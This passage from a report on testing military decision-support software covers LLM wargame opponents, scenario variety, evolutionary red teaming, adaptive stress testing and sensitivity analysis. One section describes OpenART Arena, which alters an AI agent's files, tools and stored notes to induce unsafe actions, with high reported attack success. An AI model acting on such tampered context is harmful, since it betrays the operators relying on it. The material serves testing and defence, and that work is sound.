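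If the system also played the scenarios out, the speed is harder to explain. NATO's simple border simulation took about 42 seconds per run, so 10,000 such runs in 48 seconds would need 8,750 machines working at once. None of the three accounts gives the hardware, the length of a scenario or any test data.

### A language model as the opponent

Sampled raids often follow the same enemy plan. An opponent model that reacts to the other side's actions would help, and language models can react this way without anyone writing a rule for each situation.

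In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia and fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve countries played NATO (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The game's five rounds covered about 24 hours of the crisis in total according to the paper's main text, but about 24 hours each according to an appendix.

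The institute's prompt assigned numerical weights to Russian institutions, with the highest for the Putin regime. It also penalised escalation according to the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability. If NATO used force, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1. In each round the model had to produce a single national decision, which a gamemaster checked only for obvious errors. Afterwards the players and four outside specialists on Russia assessed how plausible the model's behaviour had been.

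The attachés found the model's play coherent and recognised its mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action as typically Russian. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. Combined moves like these divided the allied players, some of whom wanted to keep up the pressure while others urged restraint.

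The specialists found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and it raised the pressure at about the same pace whatever NATO did. The specialists said real Russian decisions swing between restraint and sudden force, and one compared Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken. The simulated state also ran too smoothly, without the corruption, supply problems and distorted reports that hamper the real one.

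Wolfe suggests two causes: the escalation penalty rewarded caution, and language models tend towards the reasoned consensus in their training texts. A single game cannot separate these causes. That would take repeated games with and without the penalty, and preferably a human team playing Russia for comparison. A newer model might know more about Russia, but the same prompt would still reward caution.

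The air-defence aid in the earlier example fails when many decoys, a long communications delay and nearly simultaneous arrival coincide. A simulated opponent that escalates one step at a time would seldom launch everything within a minute, so the aid could pass every test against it and still fail against a sudden massed attack.

Language models are also poorly suited to deciding outcomes, because they can describe physically impossible interceptions. *IFPV* (2026), which proposes a system to generate and check operational plans, criticises studies that use language models as players or validators without closely connecting them to detailed simulators and numerical measures. *GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, makes this connection by joining language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework common in US defence work. Users explore courses of action in ordinary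 language, while physics-based calculations determine the outcomes.

Speed is another reason to combine methods, since a test with thousands of runs would be hard to run if a large model had to decide every turn of every missile. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame*, propose combining large models with older techniques such as behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The large model could then choose the plan of attack while a faster program handles second-by-second control.

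### Repetition and measures of variety

A common objection to generated scenarios is that they are repetitive. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that a language model tends to give similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, and that different models' answers also resemble each other. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found the same general pattern, with the models' answers clustered more densely than human answers to the same prompts.

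To measure this, researchers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average over all pairs gives a single value for the whole set, and a set of 1,000 scenarios has 499,500 pairs.

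Much of the similarity measured in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* had used for convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some repetition may well remain. The paper leaves open whether the effect is real.

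They also found that changing the prompt reliably increases measured variety. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) changed prompts by assigning personas and combined this with a different way of choosing each next token. Average similarity fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. In scenario writing, the personas might be a cautious air-force planner, a militia leader with few missiles and a commander who wants to use up the defenders' interceptors.

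Text similarity can be a misleading measure of how varied a set of scenarios is. Two air-defence briefs that differ only in whether communications are delayed by 2 or 19 seconds have almost the same text, yet the aid might pass one and fail the other. Two briefs set in different countries may read very differently but present the aid with the same raid. It is better to measure variety in the simulator's inputs. If eight parameters are each divided into ten ranges, a tester can count how many of the 56,000 three-way combinations a generated set reaches and compare that with the count for a random sample of the same size.

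Raids written by a language model could reach the aid's weak spot less often or more often than an even random sample. Suppose the model includes a delay of 18 seconds or more in only 1% of its raids, while the other two conditions each remain at 10%. The chance that 1,000 raids all miss the weak spot rises from 37% to about 90%. But a model that has learned some tactics might combine many decoys with simultaneous arrival in 30% of its raids, because that is a sensible way to attack. If one in ten of those raids also had the long delay, about 30 of the 1,000 would reach the weak spot, compared with about one in an even random sample.

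### Plausible but impossible details

Generated scenarios can contain plausible errors. In the Arctic wargame, the gamemaster missed two such errors. The model justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. The model also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

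An impossible detail in a software test can produce a false failure. If a generated cruise missile flies faster than any real one, the decision aid may rank it too late, and engineers may spend weeks correcting a fault that cannot occur in practice. An impossible detail can also make a raid too easy, which makes a pass meaningless.

Automatic checks catch some of these errors. A schema check finds a missing field but would accept a tank battalion in the middle of the sea. Comparing the file with terrain data would catch the tanks, and a table of weapon performance would catch the missile. Errors of meaning, such as the false legal claim, are harder to write rules for.

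*大小模型协同驱动的舰载机起降特情诱因生成方法* describes a Chinese method for generating causes of take-off and landing emergencies in carrier aviation. A large language model proposes causes, and a smaller model separates the plausible from the implausible. The researchers then retrain the large model to favour plausible causes and repeat the cycle. The plausible share eventually reached 94%, and experts judged that the results used correct terms and obeyed the laws of physics. At that rate, a set of 10,000 would still contain about 600 implausible cases. Such a filter can also discard strange but possible events, which testers particularly want to keep.

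Expert review can catch subtler errors, but it is slow. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), 47 experts gave 100 generated wargame scenarios a mean plausibility rating of 8.1 out of 10. The paper reports that all five conflict types exceeded its target of 8.0, although it lists asymmetric warfare at 7.9. The average rating also doesn't measure variety, since 100 copies of one good scenario would score just as well. The paper also compares its simulated opponent's actions with those of real adversaries in 50 historical cases. This check is more objective, but a language model's training data may have included accounts of those cases.

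Reviewing 10,000 scenarios at five minutes each would take one person more than 800 hours. A tester could instead ask experts to review every scenario in which the system failed and a random sample of the rest. Every failure needs review because engineers will act on it. The tester can use the sample to estimate how many of the passes come from raids that could never happen.

### Shared blind spots

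A test can also miss a system's weaknesses when the system contains a language model similar to the one that wrote the scenarios. Suppose neither model has learned that an enemy might fly missiles along a civil air route to make them look like airliners. The generator never writes such a raid, so the system gets a good result without having to recognise one.

Solid evidence shows that language models share errors, though it comes from general questions, not military scenarios. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Harder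 questions explained little of this trend. A generator from another developer should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

Shared errors also weaken automatic plausibility checks that rely on several language models voting. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the example of ten models that vote eight to two, with three of the eight sharing the same blind spot. The eight votes then contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. A standard statistical formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. If n votes all have correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

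n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Ten votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between models that tend to err together, but it found no single rule for combining votes that worked best for every pattern of shared errors.

The objection is weaker when the system under test is a set of fixed ranking rules, because such rules are not learned from the generator's training texts. The generator can still have gaps, however. The most direct safeguard is to run a second set of scenarios, written without a language model and drawn from a sampling design, incident records and the concerns of experienced operators. If the aid fails in that set under conditions that the generated scenarios never reach, the testers have found both a fault in the aid and a gap in the generator.

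## Searching for the scenarios in which a system fails

Sampling designs and language models produce scenarios without information about how the system under test will perform in them. A search program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenarios. If the air-defence aid ranks a dangerous missile first in one raid and third in another, the program tries more raids like the one in which the missile ranked third. Computational red teaming relies on such searches.

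### Red teaming as an optimisation problem

In the notation of the air-defence example, the program looks for the scenario x that does the most damage on average over the random events w:

maximise G(x) = average over w of g(M(S, x, w)), for x in X

Nobody can calculate G(x) exactly, so the program runs each scenario several times and averages the scores. Much of the published work then uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and improves it by selection and random variation. For the air-defence aid, it would work like this:

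1. The program draws 100 raids at random, each a list of eight numbers.
2. The simulator plays every raid 30 times with different random events.
3. Each raid receives a score, the average place of the most dangerous track in the aid's ranking.
4. The program picks parents from the population, favouring the raids in which the aid did worst.
5. It makes new raids by crossover, which takes some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and by mutation, which changes a few numbers at random.
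6. It returns to step 2 until the scores stop rising or the computing budget runs out.

Crossover can combine dangerous conditions from two scenarios. If one parent has 75% decoys and a short communications delay, and the other has few decoys and a 19-second delay, their offspring may have 75% decoys and a 19-second delay. That offspring meets two of the three conditions under which the invented aid fails.

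Two hundred rounds of this loop take 600,000 runs, or about a week on one processor at one second per run. Each raid is repeated 30 times because it can look damaging through luck. A program that always selects the most damaging raids also selects those that scored well partly by luck, so testers should rerun the selected raids with new random events before reporting how much damage they do.

The program also needs limits on what it may propose, because an optimiser pushes every number towards the value that makes the aid perform worst, even when no enemy could achieve those values together. One remedy is to link the numbers so that, for example, a boat with heavier weapons must also be slower.

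In 2004, Upton, Johnson and McDonald, of the American research organisation MITRE, combined evolutionary search with a simple combat simulation to find attacks that would "break Blue", the defending side, in a scenario about guarding a fixed structure. They offered the method as a complement to human red teams. Wheeler (2012), in *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming*, a report for Australia's defence research organisation, traces the term "computational red teaming" to a 2006 paper and defines it as the science of providing analytic tools that support red teaming. That definition is broad enough to include a database or a charting program.

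Wheeler writes that a program can evaluate far more possibilities than a person in the same time, and that complexity does not make its evaluations worse. He calls a computer "entirely objective, within the scope of its original programming". The qualification matters because people choose the scenario space, the simulator and the score, and those choices reflect their assumptions. Wheeler also points out that a red team can represent weather, disease or a natural disaster as well as an enemy. Adaptive stress testing relies on the same idea.

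### Abbass's levels of red team

*Computational Red Teaming* (Abbass, 2014) treats the subject as part of a wider study of risk. The book combines human reasoning with computer models and proposes a "Shadow CRT Machine", which monitors a real system's operations, challenges the system and helps its managers design remedies. Its case studies cover air traffic control technologies, human behaviour, and a system that uses brain data from its operators in real time. An article also titled *Computational Red Teaming* describes the core technique, which combines computational intelligence (the family of methods that includes evolutionary algorithms) with simulations in which many agents compete.

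Abbass and colleagues sort such red teams into five levels. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) summarises these levels. The right-hand column applies them to the air-defence example.

| Level | What learns | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| CRT0 | Nothing: the agent follows a fixed decision model | Every raid follows the same attack plan |
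| CRT1 | Each agent separately, from its own experience | Each attacking aircraft adjusts its own route |
| CRT2 | A whole team, against an opponent with a fixed strategy | Missiles, decoys and jammers improve a joint plan against an unchanged aid |
| CRT3 | Teams, in an environment that also evolves | The attack plan and the aid's ranking rule both change |
| CRT4 | Teams that also identify and unlearn their own biases | The red team detects that it always attacks from the north and tries other directions |

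Sheetz and colleagues describe CRT2 with the defenders learning, but it works equally well with the attackers learning instead. A test of a finished decision-support system belongs at this level, because the system has to stay the same throughout. CRT3 is more useful to developers, who can change the system in response to each attack. Sheetz and colleagues keep people in the loop in their own version of CRT4, because they do not think a program should make ethical judgements alone.

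### Singapore's Automated Red Teaming

DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, built a framework called Automated Red Teaming, which combines evolutionary search, parallel computing and simulation. In an experiment on urban operations, the search raised the Red force's survivability by 27% by changing only its behavioural parameters. In this kind of simulation, these describe traits such as how aggressive the fighters are or how closely they keep together. An analyst who had tested Blue's plan only against Red's original behaviour would have overestimated its safety. The figure comes from one simulated scenario, so it is weak evidence of how much an enemy could gain elsewhere.

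In *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* (2010), Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues let the search redesign Red's routes as well. Seven Blue vessels patrolled an anchorage holding ten commercial ships, and five Red boats tried to attack the ships and get away. The search set each boat's start and finish, up to five intermediate points on its route, and three behavioural parameters. This gave about 10²⁸ possible plans. Each search tried 20,000 of them, 30 times each, in MANA, a simple combat simulation from New Zealand.

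The program searched for plans that destroyed as many commercial ships as possible while losing as few Red boats as possible. Because these aims conflict, it kept every plan that no other plan improved on in one aim without doing worse in the other, a set known as the Pareto front. One plan destroyed 4.93 ships on average and lost one Red boat, while another destroyed 7.97 and lost 3.1 boats. Planners can use such a list without guessing how many boats the enemy is willing to sacrifice.

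An earlier study of the same anchorage had found that routes with three intermediate points worked best. Decraene and colleagues suspected that the simulator's time limit caused this, because runs stopped after 250 steps, before Red could reach a fourth point. They extended the limit to 2,000 steps, expecting complicated routes with feints. Instead, 137 of the 139 best plans had a single intermediate point.

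Decraene and colleagues then guessed that the anchorage was too small for more elaborate routes to help. In a second experiment with a larger anchorage, only 3 of the 46 best plans had a single intermediate point. They take this as support for their explanation, but they had also doubled the number of commercial ships, made Blue's patrols faster and cut Red to one boat, any of which could have affected the result. They had also predicted routes with three or more intermediate points, but only 22 of the 46 plans had them.

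A search finds attacks that exploit quirks of the simulator as readily as attacks that exploit weaknesses in the defence, and its output doesn't show which are which. Someone has to replay the best attacks and work out why they succeed.

The choice of score can shape the results just as much. Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, used a DSO scenario in which unarmed Red boats try to slip past three patrol boats and reach the shore. With n Red boats, a success rate s and an average loss of L boats, the score was

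score = n²s − L + n

Under the formula, certain success is worth four lost boats for a group of two and 25 for a group of five. Ranjeet and colleagues found that small groups went around the flanks, while larger ones sent some boats ahead as distractions. They attribute this difference to closer cooperation in larger groups. The formula may explain part of it, because each lost boat counts for less as the group grows.

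Red got at least one boat ashore in 95% of runs with two boats and 98% with five, so the extra boats added very little to its success rate, while average losses rose from 0.38 to 1.24 boats. Ranjeet and colleagues then reversed the roles and used the search to improve Blue's behaviour against the two-boat attack, and Red's success rate fell to 32%. They warn against concluding that Blue is now safe, because the search had prepared Blue for only one type of attack.

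### Two sides that learn together

One response to that warning is to let Red attack the improved Blue, then improve Blue again, and so on. Coevolution automates this cycle. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard form, which has two populations, such as attacks and defences. Members of one play against members of the other, and each result counts towards both sides' scores. Both populations then go through selection and variation.

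The number of runs depends on how raids and ranking rules are paired. Pairing each of 100 raids with a different one of 100 versions of the rule takes only 100 pairings, but a raid may then score well only because it was paired with a poor rule. Pairing every raid with every version takes 10,000 pairings. Repeating each pairing 30 times would take 300,000 runs in a single round, half as many as the one-sided search used in 200 rounds.

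Developers also have to decide how to combine a rule's results. Averaging them favours rules that do well against most raids, while scoring each rule on its worst result favours rules without a disastrous weakness. The second method may suit air defence better, although a single unusual run can then determine a rule's score.

Coevolution also has faults that one-sided search avoids, the best known of which is cycling. Suppose Red discovers that fast decoys crowd the top of the aid's ranking. Blue responds by giving speed less weight in the ranking rule. Red switches to fast missiles, which the new rule ranks too low. Blue restores the weight on speed, and fast decoys work again. Both sides keep adapting, but after 200 rounds the rule may be no better than at the start.

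Learning can also stall when one side becomes much stronger than the other. If every raid defeats every rule, all the rules get the same score and the search can't select the better ones. O'Reilly and colleagues call this disengagement. They also describe overspecialisation, where a competitor learns to beat some opponents and neglects others, and forgetting, where it can no longer beat an opponent it used to defeat.

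The usual remedy for forgetting and cycling is an archive of past opponents. If the program saves the most damaging raid from every tenth round, it has 20 raids after 200 rounds and can test each new rule on all of them. A rule that brings back an old weakness will then do badly. Other remedies keep some weaker competitors in the population, or let each competitor play only against its neighbours on a grid.

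Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, compared the two approaches in a simulated computer network with teams of attacking and defending programs. When only one team learned, its scores rose higher and stayed there. When both learned, the peaks were lower and the scores fluctuated. Because each team then faced an opponent that kept improving, the lower scores do not mean that coevolution produced weaker teams.

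Against a fixed attacker, the best randomly generated defender had a perfect score before any learning, so that attacker was a very easy test. A decision aid that passes every test against one fixed opponent may also have faced an easy one. But Hemberg and colleagues used populations of only ten and never tested the evolved teams against opponents from outside the training, so their experiment cannot show which approach gives the better defence.

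### When a search beats random sampling

A search works only if the scores of ordinary runs contain some hint of where the failures are. The aid's original score, the missile's rank, gives little hint because it stays at 1 until a decoy overtakes the missile, even when added decoys bring the missile close to losing first place.

If testers can see the danger scores inside the aid, they can use a finer measure. The aid fails when at least three other tracks score higher than the missile, so testers can subtract the missile's score from the third-highest score among the other tracks. A margin above zero means the aid has failed. If the missile scores 0.80 and the third-highest other track scores 0.55, the margin is −0.25. With more decoys, it might rise to −0.10. The missile may rank first in both raids, but the margin shows that the second is closer to failure.

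The invented aid fails when decoys, communications delay and timing all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges. Suppose each of these conditions raises the margin separately, whatever the values of the others. A program can then tune one number at a time, trying 39 random values and keeping the worst. For all eight numbers, this takes 312 runs and has a 95% chance of finding all three bad tenths, compared with the 2,995 runs that random sampling needs for a single hit. If the failure required four conditions, the search would need only 336 runs, while random sampling would need ten times as many as before. (These figures ignore repeats, which both methods need.)

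The search loses its advantage if the failure is isolated. Suppose the margin is −0.25 everywhere outside the pocket and jumps above zero inside it. Every raid outside the pocket then has the same score, so the program can't use scores to choose parents. Until a run lands in the pocket by luck, the search is no better than random sampling, and it may be slightly worse because mutation produces raids that resemble earlier ones and leaves other areas untested.

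Scores can also lead the search away from a failure. Suppose that a delay of more than ten seconds makes the aid switch to a simple backup rule, which works well until the delay reaches 18 seconds and then breaks down. A program that follows the scores will find that the aid does better once the delay passes ten seconds, so it will go back to testing shorter delays.

Testers seldom know in advance which of these cases they face. A sensible plan is to start with a spread-out sample, check whether the scores vary smoothly, and keep some runs random after the search begins. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

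### Adaptive stress testing

The searches described so far vary the raid and average over the random events. Adaptive stress testing instead usually starts from a given situation and lets the program choose the random events one step at a time. It returns the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

Related programs already learn attacks step by step. *Machine Learning to Automate Red Teaming for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes one from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. It attacks a simulated system of computers and physical equipment, and judges each action by its immediate and later effects. However, a program that optimizes only for damage may settle on a sequence that would almost never happen, so adaptive stress testing penalizes improbable sequences.

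Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method for ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS, the equipment that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. At each step t, the program chooses a disturbance wₜ, such as a sudden manoeuvre by one of the aircraft. The simulator moves forward and the collision-avoidance system responds. A simple form of the total reward is

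R = Σ log p(wₜ) − P

where p(wₜ) is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) of the disturbance, given what has happened so far. P is zero if the run ends in failure. Otherwise it is A + B·d, where d is the distance by which the system escaped failure and A and B are positive constants.

The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum, so the failure with the highest reward is also the most probable failure. A large value of A makes any reasonably likely failure score higher than a run without one. The term B·d gives the search the gradual score it needs, because it penalizes a near miss less than a wide one.

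For ACAS X, failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A 40-second encounter with one choice per second and only ten options per choice has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible sequences and spends most of its runs on the promising branches. The search did not need access to the internals of the collision-avoidance system, because it could steer a run by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator.

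In tests with one or several intruding aircraft, this search was better than random sampling at finding near collisions, and at finding those that were probable. A later version looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not, and its developers used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. An armed force could use the same approach to check whether an update to its air-defence aid has introduced a new weakness.

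A small calculation shows how the reward orders failures. Suppose the aid measures a missile's position twice, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation (sigma) of 100 metres. Two sequences make the aid rank the missile fourth. In the first, both measurements are off by 100 metres, or one sigma. In the second, one is off by 300 metres, or three sigma, and the other is exact. Apart from a constant that is the same for both, the log-probability of an error of z sigma is −z²/2:

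- two one-sigma errors: −(1² + 1²)/2 = −1
- one three-sigma error: −(3² + 0²)/2 = −4.5

The difference is 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so the two small errors together are about 33 times as likely as the large one. Adaptive stress testing therefore reports them first. An engineer looking for dramatic faults might well have tried the large error and overlooked the small ones.

However, the most probable sequence may not belong to the most common kind of failure. If a three-sigma error at any one of 40 measurements would cause a failure, but the two small errors cause one only at a particular pair of measurements, the 40 sequences with a large error are together slightly more likely than the one with two small errors. Repeated searches may also keep finding variations of the same failure, so testers have to direct the search toward different ones.

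In military use, it is harder to estimate how likely the enemy is to use a given tactic. Years of flight records can show how often aircraft turn or climb unexpectedly, but no such records give the probability that an opponent will make 75% of a raid decoys. If the testers assign this tactic a low probability because nobody has seen it used, the reward steers the search away from it, even though the enemy may choose it because it works. It is safer to penalize the search for improbable sensor errors and equipment faults but let the simulated enemy choose any feasible tactic without a penalty.

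### Estimating how often failures occur

Importance sampling estimates a system's failure rate by deliberately drawing too many dangerous scenarios and then correcting for the oversampling. The number of failures found by an evolutionary search does not give a failure rate, nor does the most likely failure sequence found by adaptive stress testing.

Let z stand for a complete scenario, including its random events. In the operation that the testers have in mind, z occurs with probability p(z), but the test draws it with probability q(z). Each failure then counts with the weight p(z)/q(z), and the estimated failure rate from N runs is

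(1/N) × the sum of p(z)/q(z) over all the failures

Suppose decoys, delay and near-simultaneous arrival occur together with a probability of 0.001 in the operation, and the aid fails every time they do and never otherwise. If the test draws half its scenarios from this combination, each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 failures, which gives the correct failure rate of 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001.

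The testers need to know beforehand how likely the conditions are, but not the failure rate. If the aid fails in 14% of raids inside the pocket, the same test will produce about 70 failures and the estimate will fall to 0.00014, which is again correct.

When the aid fails every time in the pocket, the importance-sampling estimate from 1,000 runs has a typical error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need almost a million runs to be as precise.

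This precision can be misleading if the testers have overlooked another pocket. Suppose a second pocket, also with a probability of 0.001, lies among the scenarios that make up the other half of the test. The true failure rate is then 0.002. A test of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing the second pocket, in which case the estimate will be about 0.001 with a small margin of error. If one run lands there, that failure has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.003.

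Search and importance sampling therefore work best together. A search finds several different pockets of failures, and the testers then build a sampling scheme that draws often from all of them and occasionally from the rest of the space. They cannot reweight the raids from an evolutionary search, because each raid depends on the scores of the earlier ones and nobody knows its q(z). The accuracy of the final rate also depends on the accuracy of p(z). For a deliberate opponent, it is better to report a separate rate for each of several assumed strategies than one overall rate.

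### Searches that change the whole environment

All these methods search a space of scenarios that someone has already described. Researchers working on AI agents have begun to let the search program change more of an agent's surroundings, or even look for flaws in the description.

Sheetz and colleagues had a simple chatbot question a planning model about possible events, hidden assumptions and gaps. ChatGPT proposed additions, and a human selected a few at each stage. They tried this in eight settings, from household cleaning to a lunar habitat. In the setting they examined most closely, a team of robots on Mars, planning performance on 200 randomised tasks stopped improving after about six rounds of questions. The chatbot may have run out of new questions by then, and any gap that neither it nor ChatGPT raised would stay in the model.

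*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches on a much larger scale. It tests AI agents that carry out long computer tasks using other software. The search gradually changes the agent's surroundings, such as its files, tools and stored notes. The task and the rules for judging safe behaviour stay fixed, for the same reason that a tester fixes the failure threshold beforehand. The collection holds more than 10,000 scenarios in 50 fields, with a median of 97 tool calls each.

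Chen and colleagues compared this with a search that could change only the agent's instructions. Changing the environment raised the attacks' success rate by about 2 percentage points in simple scenarios and by more than 17 in the most complex ones. The median gap between an agent's first use of altered information and its first unsafe action was 37 steps, so a test that examined each step separately, or stopped early, could easily have missed the connection.

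The attacks succeeded in 85% of cases across 75 combinations of agent and language model. The search made repeated attempts and used its failures to improve later ones, so this rate does not estimate how often the agents would go wrong in normal work. None of the 75 combinations was a military system. The finding about complexity still matters for command-and-control software built from such agents, because a staff's working environment includes message logs, supply records and maps that many people edit. A search that varied only the enemy's raid would not test how the software handles errors or outdated information in these sources.

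## Working out which conditions cause the failures

A successful search produces a file of failed scenarios, perhaps a thousand raids in which the air-defence aid ranked the most dangerous missile fourth or lower. These scenarios prove that the aid can fail, but the testers still have to work out which conditions cause the failures. They might find, for example, that the aid fails when a long communications delay coincides with many decoys. An engineer needs this information to decide which part of the aid to change, and an operator needs it to know when to distrust the ranking.

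A condition shared by many failed raids may be just as common in the raids the aid passed. The number of civil aircraft in the area varies evenly between 0 and 30, so about two thirds of all raids have more than ten. If two thirds of the failed raids also have more than ten, that does not suggest that airliners are confusing the aid. Testers can only make this comparison if they keep the passes, and a search program that saves only its best attacks discards them.

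The failures found by an evolutionary search are also related, because the search builds new scenarios from earlier ones. An early raid with 22 airliners and 75% decoys might score well only because of the decoys, but the raids derived from it can inherit both numbers. After 200 rounds, nearly every raid that makes the aid fail may contain about 22 airliners, even though the airliners don't contribute to the failures.

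Testers can rerun a simulated failure with one condition removed, which accident investigators can seldom do. For example, they can take a failed raid and remove the airliners while keeping everything else the same, including the random events. If the aid still fails, the airliners were not necessary for that failure. Checking eight conditions in each of a thousand failures takes 8,000 runs. The check misses both causes when either of two conditions would be enough to cause the failure, because removing one leaves the other in place. It also describes only one failure at a time, so analysts use other methods to describe the space of scenarios as a whole.

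### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variation in an outcome among the inputs that produce it. Let Y be the outcome and X₁, X₂ and so on the inputs, which have to vary independently of one another. The first-order index of input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome when Xᵢ stays at one value and all the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot as Xᵢ moves through its range, Xᵢ has a large effect by itself. The total index is

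Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the inputs except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed and only Xᵢ can still vary. The total index therefore includes the effects that Xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs. When T is much larger than S, the input works mainly through such interactions.

A short formula shows how far apart the two can be:

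Y = X₁ + X₂·X₃

The three inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ contributes a variance of 1 and the product X₂·X₃ contributes another 1, so Var(Y) = 2.

If X₂ is fixed at 3, the outcome is X₁ + 3X₃, which averages 0 because X₁ and X₃ both average 0. The average is also 0 for every other value of X₂, so the first-order index S₂ is 0. The total index T₂ comes from fixing X₁ and X₃ instead. The remaining variance is X₃², which averages 1, and dividing by the total variance of 2 gives T₂ = 0.5.

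| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.5 |

The total indices add up to 1.5 because the interaction between X₂ and X₃ counts towards both.

An analyst who changes one input at a time would normally hold the others at their averages. With X₃ at its average of 0, the product X₂·X₃ is always 0, so changing X₂ has no effect and the analyst would discard it. But raising X₂ by one raises Y by two when X₃ is 2, and lowers Y by two when X₃ is −2. When its interactions are included, X₂ accounts for as much of the variance in Y as X₁ does.

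The invented air-defence aid behaves in much the same way. It fails when decoys, delay and timing all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges, which happens in one raid in a thousand. Scoring a failure as 1 and a pass as 0 gives each of these three inputs a first-order index of only 0.009 but a total index of 0.90. The other five inputs have a total index of 0, so the testers can rule them out as causes of this failure.

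Estimating a total index takes pairs of runs. For communications delay, the program draws N raids and makes a copy of each in which only the delay is new. If yⱼ and y′ⱼ are the outcomes of raid j and its copy, the estimate is

T ≈ (1/2N) × Σ (yⱼ − y′ⱼ)² / Var(Y)

Testing eight inputs takes N original raids and 8N copies, or 9,000 runs when N is 1,000. That many runs is feasible, but too few when failures are rare. On average, fewer than two of the 1,000 pairs for communications delay would contain one pass and one failure, so the estimate would depend mostly on chance. Testers can instead use the aid's margin, which is the gap between its danger scores for the missile and for its rivals, because the margin varies from run to run. The indices then describe which inputs affect the margin across the whole space, including the great majority of raids in which the aid is nowhere near failing.

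The indices also depend on the ranges the testers choose. If every raid in the test had a delay between 18 and 20 seconds, the index for delay would be 0, even though the aid would still fail only when the delay was long. An index can show that delay matters, but not whether long or short delays cause the failures, or at what delay the failures begin.

### Finding simple ranges that contain the failures

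Scenario discovery supplies those values by searching a large set of finished runs for a few simple ranges of inputs that contain most of the failures. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Each "scenario" in this sense is a region of the scenario space, usually a box such as "decoys above 56% and delay above 14 seconds".

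One common algorithm finds the box by peeling. It starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5% of the runs, from the top or bottom of each input's range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this until the box is very small. The analyst then picks one of the boxes produced.

Suppose a different version of the air-defence aid fails whenever decoys and delay, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to more than 1.6, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. In an evenly spread sample of 10,000 raids, it fails in about 800. Cutting away the 500 raids with the fewest decoys removes no failures, so the proportion of failures rises from 8% to 8.4%. Cutting away the 500 raids with the best weather removes about 40 failures, so the proportion stays at 8%. The algorithm therefore cuts on decoys or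 delay and not on weather.

The failures fill a triangle in the corner of the space, and no box fits a triangle exactly. The analyst has to choose between boxes like these:

| Rule for the box | Raids inside | Failures inside | Share of all failures caught | Share of the raids inside that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys above 48%, delay above 12 s | 1,600 | 800 | 100% | 50% |
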